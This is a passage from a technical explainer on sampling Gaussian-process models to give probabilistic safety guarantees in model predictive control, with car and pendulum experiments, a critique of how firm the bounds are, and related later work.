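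The user doesn't know which sample is the close one, so the reachable set at step k is the union of balls of radius r_k around all N simulated states. With probability at least 1 − δ, these sets contain the real trajectory at every step. δ doesn't need to be divided among the steps, because the same close sample works for the whole run.

The sum of powers of L can still grow exponentially, as it did for the ellipsoids, but it now multiplies the small remaining error τ instead of the whole width of the band. The same sum also multiplies the noise bound w̄, and drawing more models doesn't reduce that term.

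Feedback can keep L near 1. Prajapat and colleagues adjust the control using a linear function of the state and measure distance in a norm chosen to suit the system. For the car, this gives L = 1.0016, so the sum over 51 steps is about 53. With L = 1.1, the sum would be about 1,280.

### Choosing the controls after the draw

The tolerance τ holds at every state and control in the region, so the close function stays close whatever the controller does. A planner can therefore examine all the samples, search thousands of plans and choose the best without weakening the guarantee. Some earlier methods sampled trajectories in advance to set safety margins, but Prajapat and colleagues pointed out that those guarantees hold only for a fixed distribution of starting states and controller settings.

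The 2025 paper uses this freedom in model predictive control. At each step, the controller observes the state, plans a sequence of inputs over a limited horizon and applies only the first one. The same planned sequence must keep every sampled model's predicted states within the safety limits, with a margin, and bring them by the end of the horizon into a terminal set, a region where a known control keeps the system safe.

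Replanning can fail because, after one step, the real system is in a slightly different state from the one each model predicted. From that state, a model that fits the real dynamics poorly may predict that the rest of the old plan is unsafe, and the controller may find no new plan that is safe under every model.

To avoid this, the controller drops models that the observed state has refuted. For each model, it compares the old prediction with a new one that starts from the observed state and follows the rest of the old plan. It drops the model if the two differ by more than

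c_i = L^i ‖E‖(τ + w̄) + 2‖E‖τ(1 + L + … + L^(i−1))

at any step i of the new prediction. The close model always passes this test. Every model that remains has moved by at most c_i, and the margins in the old plan were large enough to absorb the change. The controller can therefore reuse the rest of the old plan and add the terminal control at the end. If the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step with probability at least 1 − δ, and the real system respects the limits throughout.

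The margins can be much larger than the tube's radius. With L = ‖E‖ = 1 and no noise, c_i is (2i + 1)τ, and the margin i steps ahead is the sum of the earlier values, i²τ, while the tube's radius is iτ. At 31 steps, the controller needs a margin of 961τ for a tube of radius 31τ. If the sampled models also have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the extra term disappears and a margin of iτ is enough.

The test also detects some failures, because if the controller ever drops every model, either no sampled function was close to the true dynamics or one of the assumptions was false.

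### The car in a lane change

Prajapat and colleagues modelled the car with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. They treated the speed as exactly known and learned three unknown functions of heading and steering angle from 45 noise-free measurements. The car then followed a lane-change manoeuvre for 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, about three seconds.

They computed reachable sets with 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled models, each time using the smallest τ that the theorem allowed at δ = 1%. The sets became tighter as N grew, although τ eventually hardly shrank. By the theorem's formula, 200 models are enough if p is roughly 2.5%, and 20 million are enough even if p is as low as about one in four million. With enough samples, the set fitted inside the track limits.

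The sets from the older ellipsoid method grew so fast that Prajapat and colleagues could show only 14 steps, or 0.84 seconds. Beyond that, the ellipsoids were too large for the numerical computation.

The car's controls came from an optimization that used the true dynamics, so the comparison tests how each method propagates uncertainty. Planning with 20 million models would be far too slow for a moving car. In a similar car example from 2024, Prajapat and colleagues sampled on a graphics processor and needed 32 milliseconds per optimizer iteration for 20 models and 111 milliseconds for 80. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of models, 20,000 models would take about 28 seconds per iteration.

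### Seventy models of a pendulum

The second 2025 experiment includes the controller. A simulated pendulum has to reach the upright position and stay there without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity. The unknown function has one output, the change in angular velocity per step, and depends on the angle and the control. Prajapat and colleagues learned it from 36 measurements and set τ = 0.002 and δ = 0.1%, for which the theorem required only 70 sampled models. The controller stabilized the pendulum and kept it within all limits.

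To see what 70 implies, we can solve the formula for p. The experiment assumed a known limit on the measurement noise, so the whole of δ applies to the draw:

p = 1 − 0.001^(1/70) ≈ 9.4%.

Roughly one sampled function in ten must therefore lie within 0.002 of the true one at every angle and control in the region. This is plausible for such a smooth function. The true function varies by about 0.17 over the region, so τ is about 1% of its range, and 36 accurate measurements leave the sampled functions little room to vary between the measured points. The corresponding value of C + φ is about 2.4.

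The guarantee is sensitive to the value of p. If p were 5%, the probability that all 70 draws miss would be up to 2.8%, and if p were 1%, up to 49%. A single successful run isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

With the same settings, the controller is also too slow for a real pendulum. One optimizer iteration took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the 15-millisecond control step.

### How firm the 99.9% is

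Prajapat and colleagues estimated φ by drawing functions from the posterior and counting how many stayed within τ of the mean. This count has sampling error, which a binomial confidence bound can account for. For example, if 150 of 1,000 draws stay within τ, the true share is at least 11% with 99.9% confidence. The user then has to add the remaining 0.1% to δ. For rarer events, it helps to estimate the probability for each output separately. The car's probability of one in four million corresponds to about 0.6% for each of its three outputs, if each is equally likely to stay within τ.

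Checking each function at finitely many inputs introduces another error. A function can stay within τ at every grid point but leave the band between grid points, so the count can overestimate p, which makes the required N too low.

A computer also can't draw an entire function from a Gaussian process, because the function has infinitely many values. Forward sampling avoids the problem by drawing a value only when a simulation needs one:

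1. Start the simulation and find the first input at which it needs the unknown function.
2. Draw the value there from the posterior.
3. Add that value to this model's data as if it were an exact measurement.
4. Move to the next state and repeat.

The resulting trajectory has the same distribution as one from a complete random function, so the theorem still applies, provided the computer keeps all the values it has drawn for each model. Memory and computing time therefore grow with every step. The 2024 controller limited this growth by keeping only the most recent values, but Prajapat and colleagues acknowledged that its sampled functions could then change between control steps. The 2025 proof requires the close function to stay the same for the whole run.

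The Lipschitz constant is another possible weak point. For the pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues obtained the feedback rule and the norm behind L = 0.96 by sampling 100 models near the upright position. A constant that holds for sampled models may be too low for the real system. The norm bound gives a safer but often looser constant. With the squared exponential kernel, g can change by at most Bs/ℓ per unit of distance, and the user can add this to the known part's rate.

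The bound B is the hardest input to justify. With exact data, one can prove that a proposed B is too small, since the true function's norm is at least that of the posterior mean. One can't prove that B is large enough, because the true function could have a narrow bump between two measurements. If the correct C for the pendulum were larger by 2, p would drop from 9.4% to 1.3%, and the bound on the failure probability for 70 draws would rise from 0.1% to 41%.

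The true function may not belong to the kernel's space. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) describes the assumption that it does as very limiting in most cases. The squared exponential kernel's space contains only analytic functions, which have derivatives of every order. This excludes a friction force that jumps when a wheel starts to slip, however large B is.

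A weaker version of the argument can cover continuous functions outside the space. Van der Vaart and van Zanten measure how well functions in the space approximate the true one. If some h in the space is within τ/2 of the true function, a prior draw falls within τ/2 of h, and therefore within τ of the truth, with probability at least e^(−‖h‖²/2 − φ(τ/2)). The user then needs a bound on the norm of h, which can be very large if h must closely match a sharp kink. The argument still fails for a function with a jump when τ is small, because no continuous function can stay that close to it.

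### Later work

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues extended the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves through repeated trials. They draw the models once from the prior, before any trials, so for n state variables the exponent is n(B²/2 + φ(τ)). With n = 4 and B = 3, the norm alone multiplies the required number of models by e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

As trials produce new data, the algorithm moves any sampled value outside the posterior's confidence band back to its edge. If the true function is inside the band, this can't move a sampled value farther from the true function, so a sampled model that was close to the true function stays close.

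Their guarantee limits the expected total cost of a trial, such as the average damage from collisions, but an individual trial can exceed the limit. To allow for the gap between the close model and reality, they reduce the cost limit by

τ √n T² c_max / σ,

where T is the number of steps, c_max is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose n = 4, T = 100, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the safest known controller stays 10 below the cost limit under every model allowed by the prior. Then τ has to be below 0.00005, a two-thousandth of the noise, and a tolerance that small can require an enormous number of models. Vignola and colleagues describe the count as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

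In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, a controller that applied the cost limit to the sampled models stayed within it at every stage of training. A controller that applied the limit only to the mean model exceeded it in both tasks. The experiments also included a remote-controlled race car that updated its controls 60 times per second. The car started with a controller trained on recorded drives, and over three repetitions it improved while staying within the collision-cost limit. It used a group of separately trained neural networks instead of Gaussian process draws, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

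*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* surrounds a single predicted trajectory with a set instead of sampling functions. The set's size follows one differential equation. The method measures distance with a contraction metric, chosen so that neighbouring trajectories approach each other, and updates the model as new data arrive.

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (November 2026) uses noise-free data to find states from which a controller can keep the system safe. The computed set lies inside the true safe set with at least a chosen probability under the Gaussian process model. This guarantee assumes that the real dynamics are a random draw from the process, whereas the 2025 theorem assumes that they are a fixed function in the kernel's space. These assumptions differ because, as van der Vaart and van Zanten note,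 a draw from an infinite-dimensional process belongs to that space with probability zero.
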